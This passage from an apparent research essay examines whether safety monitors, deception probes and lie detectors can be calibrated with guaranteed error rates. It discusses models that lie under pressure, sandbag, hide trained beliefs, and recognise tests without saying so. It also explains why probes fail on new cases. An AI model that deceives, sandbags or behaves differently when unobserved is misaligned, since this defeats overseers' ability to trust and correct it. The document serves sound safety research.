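2. If a new unsafe model is exchangeable with these eight, the smallest attainable limit on the missed-model rate is 1/(n + 1) = 11.1%, unless the monitor flags everything. It requires a threshold at the highest unsafe separation, DarkIdol's 5.45.
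3. At this threshold, the monitor flags four of the six safe models.

The four include the two Gemma models that complied with the fewest requests, 5% and 15%. Only two models pass, both from the Llama family, and they complied with 30% and 57% of requests.

| Threshold | Limit on the missed-model rate | Safe models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 5.45 (DarkIdol) | 11.1% | 4 of 6 |
| 4.54 (abliterated Gemma) | 22.2% | 0 of 6 |
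| 3.33 (abliterated Llama) | 33.3% | 0 of 6 |

Separation classifies models with an AUROC of 0.92, but a single exception makes the strictest threshold almost useless. Accepting a 22.2% limit removes all four false alarms, but only because the lowest safe separation is 4.55 and the threshold is 4.54. The intervals around these two values are more than three units wide, so another set of prompts could easily reverse their order.

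The result also depends on which compliance rate counts as unsafe. With a cut-off of 50%, there are ten unsafe models, the limit is 9.1%, and the monitor flags three of the four safe ones. With a cut-off of 90%, there are five unsafe models, the limit is 16.7%, and the monitor flags seven of the nine safe ones. Which group a model belongs to is also uncertain, since a compliance rate of 75% measured on 20 prompts has a 95% interval of roughly 51% to 91%.

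Messenger recommends using the lower end of each interval as a more honest summary than the published separation. The highest lower end among the unsafe models is 2.53 and the lowest among the safe models is 2.79, so the monitor could have the 11.1% limit without flagging any safe model. With so few models, summarizing the same prompts differently is enough to reduce the false alarms from four to none. The lower end might be a better score, but choosing between the two scores on the same models would weaken the guarantee.

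### Why fourteen models are fewer than they look

The 11.1% limit holds only if the new unsafe model is exchangeable with the eight old ones, and there is little reason to believe this for Messenger's collection. Messenger chose the models to span several sizes, families and known types of modification, so the share of each type reflects that choice rather than how common the type is. DarkIdol is one of the eight unsafe models, but if half of the unsafe models a laboratory encountered were like it, the monitor could miss far more than 11.1% of them.

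The score was not independent of the collection either. The conformal calculation doesn't use the limits of 3.5 and 2, which Messenger fitted to these models, but it does use the harmful-content separation, which predicted compliance on the same 14 models better than the alternative Messenger tested, each model's lowest separation across the three concepts. The alternative's correlations with compliance were not significant (Pearson −0.505, Spearman −0.273).

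Shared ancestry is another problem. Nine of the 14 models are versions or derivatives of Llama, and five of those come from Llama 3.1 8B. The rest are three Gemma models, one Qwen model and one Mistral model. Six of the eight unsafe models are from the Llama family.

A standard formula shows how much information relatives can cost. Suppose that the scores of two models from the same family have correlation ρ, and that scores from different families are uncorrelated. The average score of n models is then only as precise as the average of

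n² / (n + ρ · Σ m(m − 1))

independent models, where m is the number of models in each family. For the eight unsafe models, the sum is 6 × 5 = 30. A correlation of 0.2 makes them worth about 4.6 independent models, and a correlation of 0.5 makes them worth about 2.8.

The rank argument only works with a whole number of models, but a cautious laboratory could count families instead. The unsafe models come from three families, so the smallest possible limit would be 1/4, or 25%. Grouping them by base model gives five groups and lowers that limit to 1/6, or 16.7%.

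It is unclear how similar the separations of related models are. The five models descended from Llama 3.1 8B have separations from 0.69 to 5.67, so the type of modification seems to matter more than the parent. But DarkIdol and the abliterated Gemma kept separations close to those of their parents while their behaviour changed completely. If DarkIdol's fine-tuning were applied to Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and again barely changed the separation, the new model would score about 8.4, and even the strictest threshold in the table would miss it.

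A random sample would fix some of these problems. Messenger cites a survey by Sokhansanj that found 8,608 safety-modified models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. A laboratory could draw models from that list at random, measure their compliance and calibrate on the unsafe ones. With 19 unsafe models, it could limit the average rate of missed unsafe models to 5% for further random draws from the list. The guarantee would suit someone who screens downloads from the site, but it would not cover a laboratory's own next model, which doesn't come from that list.

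### Other collections with scores and behaviour

In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) measured how well six models recognize danger. They used the Jacobian lens, a method that estimates which words each layer has made available for the model's future output. Just before each model began its answer, they took the 100 highest-ranked words or word pieces at every layer and counted how many belonged to a fixed list of safety-related terms. A model's score is the AUROC when this count is used to separate 313 forbidden requests from 320 harmless ones that contain alarming words. An automated grader then judged how many of each model's answers to the forbidden requests were harmful.

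| Model | Recognition of danger (AUROC) | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.979 | 6.7% |
| Qwen3 4B SafeRL (additional safety training) | 0.976 | 34.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.975 | 2.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.973 | 4.8% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.895 | 20.4% |
| Qwen3 4B, abliterated | 0.593 | 90.4% |

The Pearson correlation between recognition and harm in these figures is −0.93, which looks much stronger than Messenger's result, but it weakens to −0.27 without the abliterated model. Four models have almost the same recognition score, but their shares of harmful answers range from 2.2% to 34.5%.

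SafeRL is the outlier among those four, and it may be less harmful than its grades indicate. Its developers trained it to avoid flat refusals, so it tends to say that a request is illegal and then offer an alternative. According to Prosvirnin and colleagues, the grader rates plain refusals as low in harm but misclassifies these longer answers as harmful instructions. If they are right, the error for SafeRL was in the measurement of its behaviour, not in the score. They conclude that their results do not justify one universal cut-off and recommend calibrating against an approved reference model.

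They also tested each model at two lower levels of numerical precision, giving 18 configurations of only six models, five of them from the Qwen3 family. Reducing Qwen3 1.7B to 4-bit weights lowered its recognition score by 0.041, but it also lowered the share of harmful answers from 20.4% to 18.8%. A change in the score was therefore a poor guide even to the direction of a small change in behaviour.

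The two studies together include three abliterated models, all of which complied with nearly every harmful request. Recognition, as measured by the internal scores, almost disappeared in Qwen3 4B, fell partway in Llama 3.1 8B and hardly changed in Gemma 2 9B. The scores are not directly comparable, but the differences suggest that a laboratory could not treat abliterated models as a single population for calibration. Prosvirnin and colleagues explain cases like Gemma's with a possible reason from earlier work by Zhao and colleagues, which found that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions in activation space, so a model can stop refusing while still representing a request as harmful.

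*AdversariaL attacK sAfety aLIgnment(ALKALI)* (Khanna, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) covers a nominally larger collection, ranking 21 models and measuring how often attacks on them succeeded. Its index compares the distances between clusters of safe, unsafe and jailbroken answers in a model's internal representations with the spread of each cluster. The ranking includes GPT-4 and Claude, whose activations outsiders can't normally read, so a laboratory would need to establish what the index measures for those models before using it for calibration. The index runs from 0 for the best model in the collection to 100 for the worst, so adding a model can change every other score, and a threshold such as 50 has no fixed meaning.

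Internal scores can sometimes reveal a problem earlier than behavioural tests. In *emergent misalignment*, fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies an internal "toxic persona" feature that distinguishes misaligned models from aligned ones. For some training procedures, the feature indicated misalignment before the researchers' sampled answers did. This is a good reason to monitor such a feature, but guaranteeing a limit on the missed-model rate would still require calibration on enough independently produced misaligned models.

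### Deception probes across model sizes

Researchers studying deception have usually trained probes on several models with the same recipe and compared how well the probes work. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, did this for four sizes of Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters. The main dataset contained answers to factual questions under instructions to be honest or to lie. Two others covered deceptive role-play and answers that contradicted the model's apparent beliefs. Kumar also had the models answer the factual questions in eight unusual styles, such as a pirate's or a robot's. The last column averages Kumar's results for the six cases in which a probe was trained on one dataset and tested on another.

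| Size of Gemma 3 | AUROC on the main dataset | Average AUROC over eight styles | Average AUROC over six transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.999 | 0.652 | 0.53 |
| 4B | 0.998 | 0.759 | 0.55 |
| 12B | 0.999 | 0.609 | 0.58 |
| 27B | 1.000 | 0.485 | 0.42 |

The four models look interchangeable on the main dataset but differ in the other two columns, where the largest model does worst. A laboratory that calibrated on the three smaller models would have overestimated how well the probe worked on the 27B model with unusual styles.

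When Kumar added four of the styles to the training data and tested on the other four, the average AUROC rose to 0.979 for the 4B model and 0.983 for the 27B model. Kumar concludes that the larger model's weakness came entirely from narrow training data, but most of its improvement came without the added styles and may be due to a change of layer. This experiment used a different layer of the 27B model, where a probe trained without the additional styles already averaged 0.921 on the same four test styles, compared with 0.485 in the original experiment.

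The near-perfect results on the main dataset also don't measure how often a model lies. In 29% to 41% of the cases where Kumar instructed a model to lie, its response still contained the correct answer. The probes detected these responses about as well as those without the correct answer, with AUROCs of 0.999 and 0.998 for the 4B model and 0.998 and 1.000 for the 27B model. The probes seem to detect the instruction to deceive, or perhaps an intention to follow it, rather than a false answer. When instructed to lie, the 1B model avoided the correct answer 71% of the time and the 4B model 59% of the time, but their AUROCs differed by only 0.001.

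Probes can also fail in the same way on several models. One study of five Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters trained probes on one of three deception datasets from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and tested them on the other two. The average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 within a dataset, but 0.468, slightly worse than chance, over the 30 transfers between datasets.

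On every model, probes trained on role-play usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than sandbagged ones, in which the model deliberately underperforms on a test. Their AUROCs for sandbagging were between 0.157 and 0.273. Changing the sign of the score would raise the AUROC to between 0.73 and 0.84, but nobody would know to do this without labelled sandbagging cases. The role-play data are free-form dialogue and the sandbagging data are multiple-choice answers, so the probes may have learned features of the format.

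The agreement between the five models is weaker evidence than five independent failures would be, because all five processed the same transcripts, which a larger, 70-billion-parameter Llama model had written. Any peculiarity of those texts could affect all five probes. The test shows that probes can depend heavily on their training data. But because the labels describe the Llama model's behaviour, the test can't show whether a probe's score predicts deception by the model whose activations the probe uses.

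## Evidence on the labels: whether unsafe behaviour in tests represents the target model

All the guarantees so far assume that the labels are correct and that the model misbehaves in tests as it would in use. Deception is especially hard to label correctly because researchers have to infer what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve.

### Why deception is hard to label

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. They describe three obstacles: reflexes, role-play and changes in what the model believes.

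A model may mislead people by reflex, as an opossum does when it plays dead, rather than by acting on a belief about what someone will think, as a poker player does when bluffing. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably reacting by reflex. A single transcript isn't enough to distinguish the two, so researchers have to change the circumstances, such as how suspicious the listener seems, and see whether the behaviour changes as a plan would require.

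Role-play also makes the labels ambiguous. MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, includes a prompt that casts the model as a secret service agent with reasons to hide a security breach from the President. When the President asked about the breach, Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that everything was secure, which MASK would label dishonest. But Gemini also wrote stage directions about its posture and expression, which suggests that it treated the prompt as fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect such prompts in deployment, all except Gemma found most of the MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real users. Asking the question may have made the models more suspicious.

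A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a model from another developer. Gemini usually kept this identity even when they told it to stop role-playing. The same request almost always ended the role-play in MASK, and it also worked when Gemini had been told to pretend to be Qwen. If telling Gemini that it was Qwen changed its belief about itself, its claim to be Qwen was false but sincere.

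Some wrong answers are probably not attempts to fool the user. In an early version of one test from Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of labelled lies, a user says that the right answer to a multiple-choice question will help to build a weapon and asks for a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so deliberately, which a model trying to fool the user would be unlikely to do. The test has since been revised.

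Labels can miss deception too. In another MASK scenario, a church's staff know about a rodent infestation. One model admitted that the staff knew but invented reassuring details about where the rodents were. MASK's procedure labelled this answer honest because it checked only whether the model had lied about what the staff knew.

### Five possible workarounds

Smith and colleagues consider five ways around these obstacles. They find most of them valuable but none sufficient.

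| Workaround | Advantage | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Label statements the model believes to be false, whatever its intent | Such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception | Researchers still have to know what the model believes in that context |
| Take labels from the model's written reasoning | An explicit plan to deceive is usually unambiguous | Deception without a written plan counts as honest |
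| Fine-tune a known belief into the model | Researchers choose the belief | They still have to check that the model holds it |
| Study behaviour that arises naturally, especially in agents | Actions can reveal beliefs that words conceal | There are more competing explanations, and current models may not deceive strategically in such settings |
| Hope that detectors trained on simple deception generalise | It might be true | Nobody can test it without examples of strategic deception |

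Labelling statements the model knows are false seems the most practical choice for calibration. For many facts, researchers can ask the model the same question in several neutral ways and check that its answers agree. Checking what the model said also avoids a problem in the Gemma 3 pressure test, where many responses to an instruction to lie still contained the correct answer. However, questioning is less reliable if the model is keeping up a lie. The resulting guarantee would also cover only false statements, although a model can mislead people without making any.

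### What wrong labels do to the error rate

Suppose that a share ε of the calibration cases labelled unsafe don't belong there. Let m be the monitor's missed-detection rate on genuinely unsafe cases, and let m₀ be the share of the wrongly included cases that score below the threshold. Split conformal prediction limits the average for the whole mixture:

(1 − ε) · m + ε · m₀ ≤ α.

Since m₀ cannot be negative, m is at most α/(1 − ε). This assumes that the genuine cases in the calibration set still represent the unsafe cases the monitor will be used on. *Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination* (Clarkson, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves a related bound, that the error rate on clean cases exceeds its target by at most ε times the largest gap between the cumulative score distributions of the clean and contaminating cases.

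The effect of wrongly included cases depends on their scores. Honest answers labelled as lies tend to score low, which lowers the threshold, so the monitor misses fewer lies than the guarantee allows but raises more false alarms. *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (2022) finds that noisy labels typically have this cautious effect, with some adversarial exceptions. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) shows that, depending on the scores, label errors can also push the true error rate above the guaranteed limit. This could happen to a deception monitor if blatant role-play scores higher than strategic deception and raises the threshold.

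A labelling procedure may also label a share η of the unsafe cases as safe. The calibration gives no information about the monitor's performance on those cases, so the missed-detection rate over all unsafe cases could be as high as (1 − η) · α + η. The table gives both limits for a 5% target. Its third column uses the idealised probe with an AUROC of 0.98 and assumes that the wrongly included cases score like other safe cases.

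| Share of wrong labels (ε or η) | Limit on missed detections if safe cases are labelled unsafe | Missed detections and false alarms for the idealised probe | Limit on missed detections if unsafe cases are labelled safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% and 9% | 5% |
| 5% | 5.3% | 1.2% and 23% | 9.8% |
| 10% | 5.6% | 0.1% and 51% | 14.5% |
| 25% | 6.7% | Below 0.01% and 80% | 28.8% |

Leaving out unsafe cases is therefore much more dangerous than including some safe ones. The worst case is also fairly realistic, because the same cases may be hard for both the labeller and the probe. Labels based on the model's written reasoning, for example, would exclude any deception the model didn't write about, and a probe trained on them might not detect it either.

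The limit α/(1 − ε) is useful only when most calibration cases are genuine. With α = 5%, the limit is 10% at ε = 50% and 100% at ε = 95%. If existing datasets contain little or no strategic deception, as Smith and colleagues suggest they may, a threshold calibrated on them provides no guarantee about strategic deception, however many transcripts the laboratory collects.

Wrong labels also distort tests of a detector. If a quarter of the answers labelled as lies in a test set are honest, a perfect detector will appear to miss 25% of lies. A poor result on a badly labelled benchmark does not prove that the detector is bad.

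### Anthropic's study of lie detectors

Liars' Bench groups lies by the model's reason for lying and by what the lie is about. In one group, the model denies knowing something when a user states a harmful intention. In another, it claims the opposite of its established description of itself (*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, 2026). According to *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), detectors often failed when researchers moved them from one type of lie to another, particularly when the transcript alone didn't reveal the lie.

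One possible explanation is that researchers had trained the detectors on false statements the model hadn't written. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, published by Anthropic, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation by training detectors on models' own lies. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of open models in 12 settings. The models contradicted facts they had stated elsewhere, denied abilities, underperformed on purpose, agreed with users' mistakes and gave false explanations of their own answers.

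The labels came from a three-step procedure:

1. Ask the model a question neutrally and record the answer as its belief.
2. Ask again under pressure, such as a threat to shut the model down if it performs too well, and look for a contradiction.
3. Give the candidate lies and all the background information to GPT-5, which removes borderline cases.

About 25% of the labels changed in the last step. For self-sycophancy, where a model judges a statement differently because it seems to be its own, 46% were unstable. Many apparent cases of sycophancy were probably random changes of answer. These figures measure disagreement between two labelling methods, not the error remaining in the final labels. To choose a judge, the researchers compared several models with a human annotator on about ten examples of each type. GPT-5 agreed with the annotator on all the sycophancy examples and 80% of those about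 factual lies. Eight agreements out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 44% to 97%. Hopkins and colleagues say they find even their best labels hard to trust.

They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer whether a transcript contained a lie, using half of the lie types for training and the rest for testing. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on familiar types but stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 on unfamiliar types, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning. If scores follow bell curves and only the scores of lies differ between familiar and unfamiliar types, a threshold that misses 5% of familiar lies would miss between 39% and 48% of unfamiliar ones.

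Detection transferred between settings that looked alike. Training on a model's denials that it could draw ASCII art helped detect deliberate underperformance at chess, but training on factual lies didn't help with role-play. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that the detectors learned the surface features of each setting. They also consider that the labels may have been wrong, since a model playing a company spokesman may not hold the same beliefs as it does outside that role.

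Training on models' own lies didn't solve the problem, so the poor results on Liars' Bench are less likely to have come only from training on other people's text. But these detectors were fine-tuned language models that read transcripts, so we don't know whether activation probes would do better. Larger models also did well with simple prompts and no fine-tuning. Qwen3-235B reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, so not every kind of detector fails to generalise.

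### Models trained to misbehave

Well-behaved models rarely behave unsafely, so researchers often make "model organisms", which are models trained to have some property so that it can be studied. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) surveyed seven families of these models and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. For example, one model was supposed to believe secretly that its user was female, but in 23% of new situations it assumed that the user was male. Such a model may have learned only to give a certain answer.

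Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute trained 13 new models from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. Each model mentions its hidden belief in its written reasoning but denies it in its answer. The researchers discarded transcripts without clear signs of the belief. They also tested some of the models on new tasks. For instance, a model that secretly believed its user was female used feminine word forms when it translated the user's sentences into French. Across such tasks, the models based on the newer Qwen acted on the trained belief about gender 78% of the time.

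The researchers trained separate detectors for each model and set the thresholds so that the detectors flagged 1% of ordinary answers. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers not flagged, so 0.5 is chance. The first two detectors are activation probes, and the third uses the model's probabilities of answering yes or no to unrelated questions.

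| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Both probes still ranked lies above honest answers fairly often, but the Apollo probe's threshold now barely separated the two. If its false-alarm rate had stayed at 1%, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 would mean it detected only about 5% of the lies. Training isn't the only cause, since the Apollo probe also did badly when the researchers used prompts instead to produce the secret belief about gender. The Did-You-Lie probe reached 0.85 on those prompted versions, so fine-tuning may explain its decline.

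A laboratory could use such models as reference models, but it would have little reason to consider them exchangeable with a target whose misbehaviour arose in ordinary training. Cooney and colleagues produced the hidden behaviour by recording models that followed a secret instruction, then training them to behave the same way without it. The resulting behaviour probably still resembles prompted behaviour, while lying that arises in ordinary training could begin at any stage of that training and have a different internal form.

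The way researchers select the reference models creates another difference from the target. To show that a model is lying, researchers must show that it believes something else, which is a form of lie detection. The collection can therefore include only models whose lies are detectable in some setting. A target that hid its beliefs more thoroughly could not have been a reference model, so exchanging it with one would change the distribution.

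Thirteen models would also be too few for a 5% limit, even if the target were exchangeable with them. They cover only seven kinds of hidden behaviour and come from two closely related base models. Models deliberately trained to have hidden behaviours could be harder to monitor than natural cases, which would make the calibration conservative, but nobody has enough natural cases to check.

Training the target model against a detector can change what the detector's score means, in which case a calibration made before that training no longer applies.

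### What imperfect detectors can still do

One reply to this pessimism is that a detector can be useful without a guaranteed error rate. Smith and colleagues themselves write that a deception detector "with any signal at all" could reduce risk. Cooney and colleagues find it plausible that lie detectors could contribute to a wider set of auditing tools, but they think current methods are far from supporting high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

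Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that an answer is deceptive, and the detector flags 50% of deceptive answers and 10% of honest ones. By Bayes' rule, an alarm raises the probability of deception to 36%, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to 6%. If the detector catches only 20% of deceptive answers, an alarm still raises the probability to 18%, but the absence of an alarm lowers it only to 9%. An auditor who doesn't know the true detection rate can therefore still use alarms to decide what to investigate. The unknown rate is a bigger problem for deciding whether to release a model, because that decision usually relies on the absence of alarms.

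*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) studied the use of a lie detector to choose which responses expensive reviewers should check. The detector helped reviewers focus on likely lies, but false alarms could rise to impractical levels when its training data differed from the responses it had to judge. Even triage therefore needs training examples that resemble the cases in use.

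Smith and colleagues also suggest a way to test a lie detector's usefulness without labelling individual lies. Two equally good players compete in a game that rewards lying, and only one has the detector. If that player wins clearly more than half the games, the detector provides useful information. This avoids many disputes about labels, but the win rate doesn't measure what share of lies the detector misses.

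*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (FAR.AI deception team, 2026) gives a reason to expect improvement. A model that deceives consistently across many situations probably needs an internal representation of the truth it is hiding, and a probe might be able to read it. The team acknowledges that researchers still don't know how to be confident that a probe will work on unfamiliar cases.

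### When the model recognises a test

Even correctly labelled tests can misrepresent a model's behaviour in use if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of tasks it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 99.7% of test prompts, a laboratory that runs 10,000 of them should expect 0.3 unsafe cases. The laboratory will probably find none and conclude, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 0.03%. That bound is correct for test prompts, but the rate in use could be 1%, more than thirty times higher.

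The missed-detection rate has the same problem. Some kinds of misbehaviour might occur both in tests and in use, while others might occur only when the model detects no sign of a test. If the second group makes up 20% of unsafe cases in use and the monitor misses all of them, a 5% missed-detection rate in tests becomes 24% in use.

A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so a laboratory that looks for signs of recognition in the model's written reasoning may miss them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations and Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%, but the share of cases in which the model spontaneously mentioned being evaluated fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

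Asking a model afterwards doesn't reveal whether it had recognised the test while it was answering. Donnelly and colleagues therefore trained Qwen3.5-27B to print a section sign in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, while rarely mentioning this in its reasoning. The sign labels each interaction, and the table shows how often the model printed it.

| Prompts | No statement about testing | Told it was an evaluation | Told it was not an evaluation |
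|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 63.2% | 83.3% | 0.9% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% |
| WildChat (conversations with real users) | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% |

The sign clearly depends on whether the model is told that it is being evaluated. When it isn't told, the model seems to rely mostly on the format of exam questions. It printed the sign for few of the harmful requests, and almost never in agent tasks, even when told that they were evaluations. The earlier calculation used the 99.7% rate for MMLU. At HarmBench's 5%, the same laboratory would expect 95 unsafe cases instead of 0.3, so the size of the problem depends heavily on the kind of test.

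Donnelly and colleagues then checked whether internal signals could predict the sign before the model printed it. They built the detectors on the original Qwen model, which had not learned what the sign meant. Across four benchmarks, the best of ten linear probes had a median AUROC of 0.661. The best result from the Jacobian lens, the method Prosvirnin and colleagues used to measure recognition of danger, was 0.717. The best result from activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations, was 0.632. Each figure is the best of several attempts, so performance on new data might be lower.

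The experiment used only one model organism, which printed a sign rather than hiding misbehaviour, so it doesn't show that a model would behave worse when it believed it was unobserved. Other evidence is mixed. Donnelly and colleagues cite studies in which changing a model's awareness of a test altered its safety-related behaviour, sometimes in opposite directions for different models. They also cite a study in which adding or removing explicit mentions of testing had at most small effects on answers.

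If awareness does affect behaviour, a laboratory could try to calibrate only on cases where the model hasn't recognised the test. But filtering with the available detectors would also discard most of the usable cases. With an AUROC of 0.717, and assuming bell-curve scores, a filter that removed 95% of the recognised tests would also remove about 80% of the unrecognised ones. A 5% limit at 95% confidence requires at least 59 unsafe cases, so the laboratory would need to start with about 290 unsafe cases that the model hadn't recognised as tests.
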